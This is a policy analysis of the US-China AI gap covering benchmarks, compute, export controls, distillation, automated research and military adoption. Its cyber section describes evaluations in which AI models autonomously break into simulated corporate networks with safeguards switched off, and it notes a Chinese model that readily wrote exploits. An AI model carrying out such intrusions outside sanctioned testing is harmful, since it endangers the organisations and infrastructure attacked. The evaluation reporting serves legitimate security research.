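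CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much the choice of test matters.

| Test | Kind of task | Access to tasks | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition mathematics | Public | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Public | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing existing software | Public | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning puzzles | Mostly private | 79% | 46% |
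| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | Private | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking challenges | Public | 71% | 32% |

Someone who saw only the first three rows would conclude that DeepSeek had nearly caught up.

One explanation is that developers tune their models to public tests. The questions and answers circulate online and can end up in the training data, and a developer can practise on similar tasks or publish only the flattering results. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI's figure was eight months. Z.ai likewise placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on PortBench CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6. Moonshot's published results put K3 ahead of Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and ahead of Fable 5 on 12, by the count of scaling01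 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Tuning can't fully explain these results, though. The widest gap in the table is on the hacking challenges in the last row, which are public, while K3 nearly won on Artificial Analysis's private office tasks. Chinese models seem to fall furthest behind on long or unusual problems where one mistake can ruin the result, whether or not the problems are public. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, made a similar point to China Daily, saying that Chinese models are broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and using tools.

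The lag between open-weight and closed models is a convenient proxy for China's lag behind the US, because outsiders can test open-weight models freely and the strongest ones are Chinese. But it could overstate China's lag, because China also has closed models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 4. Any overstatement is probably small at the moment. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, was the top Chinese system on the November index, and Tom's Hardware reports that Qwen 4 had a lukewarm reception.

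The American lead in hacking also depends on which version of a model someone can use. CAISI and UK AISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. A criminal might get more help from K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from writing exploits, than from a stronger American model that refuses. An American intelligence agency with access to the unrestricted version would have the full lead.

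All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. American companies also test models internally before selling them. If both sides hold models back for equally long, the comparison of released models stays about right. American companies have far more compute for training models that they do not sell, so unreleased models are more likely to widen the American lead than to narrow it, but this is a guess.

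### From months to capability

A lag in months does not show how much more the leading model can do. One way to estimate this uses the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long each task takes a skilled person. For several years this length has grown roughly exponentially. If it doubles every D months, and one side is L months behind, then the leader's model can complete tasks that are longer by a factor of

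2^(L/D).

A lead of one doubling time gives a ratio of 2, and a lead of two gives a ratio of 4. The result depends heavily on the doubling time, D. Several estimates of D made in 2026 are close to four months, while UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put it at roughly eight months for cyber tasks.

| Lead | Ratio of task lengths if D is 4 months | Ratio if D is 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 1.4 |
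| 7 months | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 18 months | 23 | 4.8 |

Suppose the best American model can do jobs that take an expert 16 hours, and that the length of job the best models can do doubles every four months. A Chinese model four months behind could then do 8-hour jobs. One seven months behind could do jobs of just under 5 hours, and one 18 months behind could do jobs of about 42 minutes.

The formula assumes that both sides move along the same curve, with China later. The results above suggest this is only roughly true. K3 was level with the best American models at building web pages but far behind them in mathematics, so no single value of L fits both.

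A ratio of 3.4 also doesn't mean that the United States is 3.4 times as powerful. Task length measures difficulty, and the value of doing harder tasks depends on what people need done. The weaker model may do nearly as well on a 16-hour job if a team can split it into two 8-hour parts and have an engineer check that they fit together. But when a job can't be split, a modest difference between models can determine whether it gets done. K3, for example, made progress on many of the Chrome flaws, but an attacker who needs control of the program gains little from an attack that nearly works.

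The tasks are also simpler than real conflict. The simulated network had no defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. A model that can finish a 20-hour attack in the simulation might fail in the first hour against a competent security team. The ratio of task lengths could greatly overstate or understate the effect on the strategic balance.

### The size of the lead in late 2026

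Several estimates of how far Chinese models lag, made in the second half of 2026, are close together. Epoch compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and found a gap of six to seven months, according to Tom's Hardware. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. In September, the browser maker Mozilla estimated a lag of four months for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that DeepSeek's breakthrough had cut the gap to two or three months, but he did not describe a measurement. The nine-month figure is a projection of what the gap might become if American restrictions have a greater effect.

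Released American models are probably four to nine months ahead of released Chinese models in general ability, with six or seven months most likely. The American models are almost certainly ahead, since Epoch, CAISI and UK AISI all found this with different methods. There is perhaps a three in four chance that the true gap falls within the range. The estimates are not fully independent, because the testers share some benchmarks, and most were made before Fable 5.2 came out. For unreleased models, the range is little more than a starting point.

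Better measurement might not change many minds in Washington. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, asked people there how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. Many still believed that China was catching up, although Epoch's index does not show this.

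Today's lag may be the wrong number for a government considering a slowdown. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that part of China's capability comes from American chips and models. They would rather know how large the gap would be if the American companies slowed down, which depends on how much of its progress China could sustain without them.

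## What widens or closes the gap

How long the American lead lasts depends on the resources each side has to build its next models, and on how much Chinese developers can learn from American models. The United States is far ahead in chips and private investment. China generates more electricity and has many of the world's best AI researchers, but it can't make full use of either without more chips.

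### Chips, electricity, money and people

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the AI compute that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024 (*Hyperscalers control most compute*). China owns about a tenth of global compute, but Chinese developers can use more than that. The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leave out smuggled chips, and they count chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia, for example, as belonging to the data centre's owner.

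The difference in new production is larger. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei makes fewer chips, and each is less powerful. Chan told Congress in April that Huawei was aiming to make 750,000 of its latest model, the Ascend 950PR, this year. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places that chip between Nvidia's H100 and H200, and the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest line. Epoch's comparison leaves out other Chinese companies, which together sell about as many AI chips as Huawei, but it also leaves out the chips made by Google and Amazon.

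Huawei will probably fall further behind Nvidia, whose chips are improving faster. The research firm TrendForce reports an estimate that Huawei's output would drop to 2 percent of Nvidia's in 2027 even if Huawei made four million chips that year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compared the two companies' published plans and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

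Epoch AI thinks a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is Huawei's main constraint. Chan puts more weight on the limits of China's chip factories. SMIC, one of China's two largest contract chipmakers, can't buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, so it uses older ones, which must expose the same layer several times to print the finest circuits. Each extra pass costs money and can spoil chips. SMIC has begun testing a Chinese-made version of the older machine, and Chinese factories hope to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within a year or two. Even if Huawei's output of computing power grew fivefold, it would be only about a fifth of Nvidia's current output.

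Electricity favours China, which generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, compared with about 4,400 in the United States. Spare power can partly make up for weaker chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, for example, links 384 processors into one system and uses nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable systems, according to Tom's Hardware. But spare power can't train a model without chips, so electricity would become a much bigger advantage for China if it ever had enough of them. Better chips also do more computing with the same amount of electricity. Nvidia claims its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much computing per megawatt as the previous generation.

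The gap in private investment is also wide. Alibaba's three-year plan comes to about $18 billion a year, while the four American companies in Chan's testimony planned to spend an average of more than $160 billion each in 2026. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, about what Nvidia's data-centre business now takes in every ten days. Chinese state funds make up only part of the difference. But American spending depends more on investors' confidence, and they could cut it quickly if AI stopped paying off.

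The two countries are much closer in research talent. According to Chan, Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Many of them work for American universities and companies, so this is not a count of the researchers available to China, and the United States would probably hurt itself by driving these researchers away. Researchers in China have also become very good at saving compute. DeepSeek, for example, found a way to use less compute when selecting the parts of a long text that matter to a model's next word, and Z.ai adopted it.

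### How export controls work, and what gets through

American companies need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to sell advanced AI chips to China. BIS introduced the requirement in October 2022 and tightened it a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Other rules cover the machines that make chips, including some that foreign companies build with American technology.

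BIS sorts chips mainly by *total processing performance*. This is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H200 can do about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

Until this year BIS would normally have refused to license such a chip for China. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers, and in January BIS issued the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now consider applications case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory speed is under a set limit. The seller must show that its exports will not delay American orders, and it may ship no more than half as many chips to China as to American users. An independent American laboratory must also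 test the chips. The US government takes 25 percent of the revenue.

Nvidia and AMD asked to export 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved nearly 880,000, as Eastland and Ford found in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. If most of the approved chips were H200s or AMD's equivalent, they would have given China more computing power than all the 950PRs Huawei planned to make this year.

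Few of the US-approved H200s reached mainland China, because Beijing restricted the imports. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of the chips each buyer could purchase under US licences had to stay outside the mainland. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in October, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

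Smugglers bring in other chips. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. In WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Representative Gregory Meeks says that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged under oath on 1 December that some American AI chips had reached China in breach of the rules, which Huang had previously denied. According to Meeks, Huang did not specifically say they were Nvidia's chips. Huang maintains that his company obeys the export laws.

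Renting chips abroad may matter more than smuggling them. For years, Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best American chips could apparently rent time on them in other countries. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their leading models this way in Southeast Asia. On 16 November BIS released a rule against the practice, due to take effect three days later. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance. That equals about 760 H200s, while a frontier developer needs many thousands. BIS also claims that its 2023 rules already banned such rentals, which may surprise many of the companies involved, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*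 (2026).

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Even the lower figure is more than four times the annual rate of the licensed H200 sales. Nvidia expects no effect on its total revenue, because other customers are waiting for the chips. If many of those customers are American, the rule would widen the gap in compute by increasing the American supply of chips as well as reducing China's.

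### Whether the controls work

After four years of export controls, Chinese models are only about half a year behind US ones. The controls may have done little, or they may have kept China from catching up, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

There is good evidence that Chinese companies need more American chips than they can get. Executives in China say so, although they may partly be trying to persuade Beijing to allow more imports. Companies' orders are stronger evidence. Alibaba sought about 950,000 American chips and received approval for 75,000. It would have had little reason to ask for so many if Chinese chips could do the same job at the same price.

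The main argument against the controls is that they help China build its own chip industry. Huang argues that a ban protects Huawei from competition and that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He has an obvious financial interest, having called China a $50 billion market. Chan, who has no such interest, says the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but probably sped up Chinese chipmaking over the longer term. Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the country's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had supplied at least 90 percent before 2023. The Chinese share rose partly because imports fell, but Huawei and its rivals are also making many more chips.

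Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied in January that China would develop its own chips anyway, and that selling it American ones would only help it in the meantime (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). Beijing's treatment of the H200 supports him. When Washington allowed the sales, Beijing itself kept most of the chips out and went on protecting Huawei's market. It had also started its main chip industry programmes years before the 2022 controls. But the controls may be part of why China no longer trusts American suppliers, and Washington can't easily restore that trust by issuing licences.

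Both sides could be right, because the controls probably hold Chinese AI back for the next several years but strengthen the Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. That trade-off is good for someone who expects AI to transform the strategic balance by 2030, but looks worse to someone who expects a long contest over adoption.

Congress seems likely to tighten export controls. The bills listed in *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* (The Business Times) would let Congress block chip sales, require location tracking in advanced processors, and press allies to stop servicing Chinese chipmaking tools.

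### How a follower catches up

Following is usually cheaper than leading, because a company that reads in a published paper that a method works can skip most of the experiments that failed along the way. American frontier developers publish fewer of their methods than they used to, but when they release a better model, competitors still learn at least that the improvement is possible.

Releasing a model's weights gives away more, because a competitor can download the model and train it further, though the release may not include the original data or methods. Chinese developers once learned a lot from Meta's open models. Now the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so open weights help American companies at least as much as Chinese ones. Airbnb, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent.

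*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a large number of questions to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers, and trains a weaker "student" to produce similar ones. The developer does not need the teacher's code or parameters. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about secretly distilling a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

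Anthropic said in February that Chinese laboratories had collected 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Lawfare noted. If the exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, they would total 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its 2024 model, V3, on nearly 15 trillion tokens, about 900 times as many. A model can learn far more per token from another model's answers, a method called distillation, than from ordinary web pages, but it still needs a great deal of other training.

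The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September 2026, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They said the companies spread their requests over many routes and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. They also thought the Chinese government probably knew about this, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered the extraction.

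China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. It said that AI companies everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused Washington of double standards and of seeking a monopoly. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance. In the replies reported in AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), neither ministry addressed the alleged breaches of the American companies' terms.

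The distillation probably happened on a large scale, since several American companies reported it independently, although outsiders can't check their records. Its importance is less certain. Chan considers it a serious problem but not a full explanation of China's progress, because distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and Chinese laboratories have published innovations of their own. Laboratories also can't distil a model until another developer has released it, so distillation is better for staying a few months behind than for taking the lead.

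Theft could close the gap faster. In 2024 the Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A spy who copied the parameters of the best American model would give China the same model at once. China would still need chips to run it widely, and would fall behind again when the next American model came out unless the spy had also stolen the methods for building new models.

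### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that Chinese developers stay close mainly by getting around the chip controls and distilling American models. If the United States and its allies stopped both, the company says, they might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead".

In Anthropic's first scenario for 2028, the United States catches more smugglers, stops Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, and makes it hard for China to buy or maintain chipmaking tools. American models are one to two years ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. Most of the world runs on American AI. Anthropic expects the lead to deter aggression and to give Washington more influence over Beijing on AI safety.

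In the second scenario, the United States has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers gain access to more critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres to much of the world. These data centres use Chinese chips, which China can spare because its own developers use American ones.

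Anthropic has an interest in the policy it recommends, because Chinese companies sell competing models at lower prices and chips that Nvidia can't sell to China are available to American developers such as Anthropic. This does not make the argument wrong, but the paper does not show how it arrived at its figure of 12 to 24 months. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Converting that ratio into months requires knowing how much a compute shortage slows progress, which nobody has measured well.

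Simple arithmetic shows how slowly China would have to progress for the claim to hold. Suppose the best American models gain 15 points a year on a capability index, close to the recent pace on Epoch AI's index, and the best Chinese model is 9 points behind, or about seven months at that pace. In two years the best American models would be 39 points above China's present level. For the lead to be 12 months by then, China would have to take three years from now to reach that level, gaining 13 points a year. For a 24-month lead, it would have to take four years, gaining just under 10 points a year.

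The lower end of Anthropic's range would therefore require Chinese progress to be about an eighth slower than American progress, and the upper end about a third slower. Better enforcement might be enough to reach the lower end. Reaching the upper end would probably also require American progress to speed up.

### When AI does the research

American progress could speed up if AI systems did more of the AI research. A researcher thinks of a change to the training method, writes the code, runs an experiment and uses the result to choose the next one. An AI system that can do some of these steps lets a company test more ideas. The better ideas produce a better model, which the company then uses for research. If each round helps the next one enough, a small lead can grow.

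Automating AI research would also make China's human researchers a smaller advantage. A company can run as many automated researchers as its chips allow, so the country with several times as much compute could also run several times as many of them.

Suppose the leader, still 9 points ahead, doubles its pace to 30 points a year while the follower continues at 15. After a year the gap is 9 + 30 − 15 = 24 points, or about 19 months of progress at the follower's pace. The gap would be smaller if the follower sped up too.

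| Leader's points in the year | Follower's points in the year | Gap at the end | Time to make it up at the follower's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 9 points | 7 months |
| 30 | 15 | 24 points | 19 months |
| 30 | 22.5 | 16.5 points | 9 months |
| 30 | 30 | 9 points | 4 months |

Comparing release dates, the usual way to measure the lag, would miss much of the change in the second row. At the end of the year, the follower has reached a level that the leader passed less than ten months earlier, so an analyst using this method would report a lag of about ten months. But the follower would need another 19 months to match the leader's current model.

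Several things could keep the lead from growing like this. The most important is probably the time that experiments take. If experiments take up a fraction *s* of research time, and AI makes everything else *k* times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

If experiments take up half of research time, making the rest of the work ten times faster speeds up research by a factor of only 1.8. Even instant coding could at most double the speed of research. Companies could run more experiments at once, but these need chips that they also use to serve customers and train their next large models. Good ideas may also get harder to find.

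Leaks also limit how far the gap can widen. The idea behind a better training method might fit on a page, which would make it easier to leak than a model's parameters, which fill a large file. If an American company's AI systems found such a method in March and a departing employee took it to a Chinese competitor in June, the competitor would benefit from months of automated research without running any of it. Chinese developers can also automate research with their own models, or with American ones if they can get access.

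The evidence from 2026 shows AI doing much more of the work of AI development, but it doesn't show that progress has doubled. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May. In September it reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind those percentages. OpenAI said the same month that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

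An independent test was less encouraging. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The agents could run experiments but were worse at working out what was worth concluding from them, and faster programming does not speed up that part of research.

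If the rate of progress doubled, Epoch AI's index would rise by roughly 30 points a year. The best score rose by 17 points in the 13 months to September 2026, or about 16 points a year, which is close to the earlier trend. The index could lag behind what companies have in their laboratories, and the jump in Claude's share of research is too recent to have affected many released models. If automated research is going to widen the American lead, the first clear sign should appear in models released in 2027.

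## How better models become military and economic strength

A better model adds nothing to a country's strength until its armed forces, spies or companies use it. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months effectively meaningless for the military, because armed forces need years to absorb AI. That is probably right about missiles and ships, but much less true of hacking, where a new model can be useful within days.

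### From a model to usable force

Suppose a new American model is excellent at finding camouflaged missile launchers in satellite photographs. Before it can change a battle, the armed forces need access to the model and a way to connect it to their systems. They also need tests that show when it fails, enough missiles to hit what it finds, trained crews, and a doctrine for using it.

The US military can lose access to frontier models even when the developer is American. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks, and it won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. It then refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

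Integrating models into military systems is often harder. The Cipher Brief reports that OpenAI's Pentagon contract gives access only through the cloud, so nobody can build its models into a drone or a missile. An enemy would try to cut that connection early in a war. In March 2026 the US Army announced a project to develop AI that works with poor communications or none, but the project is still at an early stage. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most military AI programmes stall between prototype and trusted use. The data are messy, the older systems aren't compatible with the AI, and nobody has settled who may act on the model's answer.

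AI can speed up software and analysis more than steps that need steel, explosives or soldiers' time. The estimates below are rough, but their order is fairly reliable.

| Route | What the state must add to the model | Time to first serious use | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Computers, tools, a way into the target | Days to months | Getting in and staying hidden |
| Intelligence and planning | Secure networks, clean data, trained staff | Months to two years | Integration and trust |
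| New weapons | Factories, materials, crews | Three years or more | Production and training |

### Cyber operations

A state can hack with AI without having to manufacture a weapon. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish UK AISI's 32-step network attack test, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. By May a newer version had succeeded in six of ten attempts and had also completed a simulated attack on industrial control equipment that no earlier model had managed, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

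Those networks were weakly defended, so UK AISI spent five months building a harder one called Zero Energy, with standard corporate protections and no planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never finished.

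The testers told the models only to take control of the Windows systems in the company's research network, and the models worked out how by testing their own hypotheses and building their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A thousand runs at that price would cost $168,000, far less than one modern cruise missile.

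The American advantage in compute also matters for cyber attacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that, for seven earlier models, each tenfold increase in the compute used on an attack added roughly the same amount of progress. The gains had not levelled off at the largest amounts tested. A country with more chips can therefore push each attack further as well as run more attacks.

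The Zero Energy result is still some way from a military capability. A configuration mistake let the models reach protected services without first breaking in from outside. The testers had turned off one of Windows' main password defences. The network had automated protection but no security staff, who might have noticed an intruder during those 15 hours. OpenAI's usual safeguards were also off. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

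Models have had less success against harder targets. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39 percent success rate for that model on challenges rated hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenges in the harder elite category. A well-run military command network is probably closer in difficulty to the elite challenges than to Zero Energy.

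Breaking into a network is also only part of an attack. The hackers who cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015 had spent months inside the electricity companies' networks, but engineers restored power within about six hours. AI could shorten the preparation, but it would not stop engineers from switching the power back on. Some disruptions do last longer, and Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack left some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions down for days. A few days of confusion in ports and railways could matter a great deal at the start of an invasion, but much less in the second year of a war.

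Defenders can use the same models. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month-long trial in which teams at nine British government organisations used them to search published code for weaknesses. They found 407 at a cost of £13,000, or about £32 each. One weakness would have let an outsider run commands on a government system by posting a specially written comment. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses. People still had to repair the code, and the models produced candidates much faster than people could check them. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two government pilots have helped to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses.

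The best use of a short lead may be for a country to repair its own systems first. Anthropic did something like this with Project Glasswing, which gave large technology companies early access to Mythos so that they could fix the vulnerabilities it found, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. But repairing widely used software also protects the Chinese organisations that use it, and closes holes that American spies might have used. Many hospitals and power stations also run old equipment that nobody can repair quickly.

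The model may also matter less than the tools around it. The consultancy Booz Allen tested nine American and nine Chinese models on a full intrusion without supporting software, and only Claude Mythos completed it. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, the differences disappeared once the models had inexpensive supporting software. The British government trial found that many models near the frontier were about equally good at scanning code when experts had divided the work well. On Zero Energy, by contrast, a newer model succeeded every time and an older one never did. A lead seems to matter most when the model has to solve an unfamiliar problem alone.

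Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models at hacking during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the United States might have this ability to itself for about half a year. That is long enough to break into many networks, but attackers would have to keep their access as defenders' models improved.

### Intelligence and planning

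The Pentagon describes combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), Kahl says that AI matters most in the orienting step, where analysts have to make sense of far more images and intercepted signals than they can review. American forces already use a system called Project Maven for this, and it has also helped Ukraine follow the battlefield.

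Maven was first used quickly but took years to spread. The Pentagon started the project in April 2017 and was using its first software against the Islamic State eight months later. In 2024 it was still paying to extend the system to more commands. A better model could now spread faster, because the data connections and trained users already exist. An armed force without them would first have to build the connections and train the users, even if its model were better.

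China's progress in military AI is hard to judge. The Cipher Brief reports that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek to modernise its health-care systems, but we can infer little from that about targeting or planning. China's armed forces may get civilian models more easily than the Pentagon does, but they have not fought a major war since 1979, so they have less recent experience for judging whether a model's advice would work in combat.

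Missile stocks and enemy countermeasures also limit what faster analysis can achieve. If a headquarters can find 200 targets a day but has missiles for only 50, a model that finds 400 will help it choose better targets, but it can still strike only 50. An enemy can place decoys, feed the model false signals and move its launchers more often. Kahl expects models to recommend targets, weapons and supply plans, but said in late 2025 that armed forces were nowhere near using AI as a senior adviser on strategy.

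### A timetable for a new weapon

Suppose a new missile needs 24 months for design and testing, then another 24 for production and training. If AI halves the design and testing time, the missile still takes 36 months. Even if AI could design and test it in almost no time, production and training would still take 24 months, more than three times as long as a seven-month lead.

A follower whose models are seven months behind would start the same project seven months later. Its progress after that depends on its factories as well as its models.

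| Case | Start (month) | Design and testing (months) | Production and training (months) | Ready (month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader without AI | 0 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Leader with AI | 0 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Follower, equally fast | 7 | 12 | 24 | 43 |
| Follower, production and training twice as fast | 7 | 12 | 12 | 31 |
| Leader with automated factories | 0 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Leader, new software for existing drones | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

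If both sides are equally fast at everything else, the lead in models gives the leader seven months as the only side with the missile. That period begins three years after the leader's model appears, when the follower has had an equally good model for 29 months and could have used it to design a countermeasure. If the follower can produce weapons and train crews twice as fast as the leader, it gets its missile five months before the leader.

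Automated factories would shorten this timetable most. Machines that run day and night, making parts that AI has redesigned to suit them, might cut production time from two years to a few months. But the advantage would go to the country with the factories, which might not be the one with the best model.

New software alone can improve some weapons. Ukrainian pilots steer some drones by video until the enemy jams the signal, and then image-recognition software on board guides the drone to its target. An army that already owns 50,000 such drones could install a better version of that software in weeks, which is why the change in the last row of the table fits within a seven-month lead.

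The comparison also assumes the lead stays at seven months. If AI comes to do much of the research, the follower might need 24 months to match the model the leader has at month 12. Only the leader would then have a weapon begun with that model for two years, even if both sides had equally good factories.

### The case that adoption decides

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that inventing a technology first matters less than spreading it through the whole economy. In the late 19th century, Germany led in chemistry, but American industry spread machine tools more widely and trained far more ordinary engineers to use them, and the United States became the larger industrial power. In Ding's theory, the scarce resource is people skilled enough to adapt a general technology to thousands of particular jobs.

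Michael Horowitz makes a similar argument about armed forces in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). What he calls adoption capacity depends on how much money an innovation requires and how much an organisation must change to use it. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but its navy saw carriers mainly as support for battleships, and its air force controlled their aircraft until 1939. By 1941 Japan and the United States were better at carrier warfare. A military that uses AI only to write the same reports faster could waste a lead in the same way.

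In Foreign Affairs, Kahl forecasts an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which the United States leads in advanced models and AI services while China leads in putting AI into machines and factories. He also expects China to spread cheaper, slightly weaker systems abroad. In his conversation with Chivvis, he compares this split with the present economy, where America is strongest in services such as finance and China in manufacturing.

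According to Kahl, China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while the United States installed about 35,000. China has roughly eight to ten times as many factory workers, so the two countries add robots at a similar rate per worker. In a long war, though, the total matters more, because the same factories can turn out drones, engines and batteries in large numbers.

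Ding himself argued in 2023 that China was better at inventing technology than at spreading it across its economy, so people who count patents and leading companies overrate its power. The use of robots in large car and electronics factories is consistent with his view if smaller firms elsewhere use little AI.

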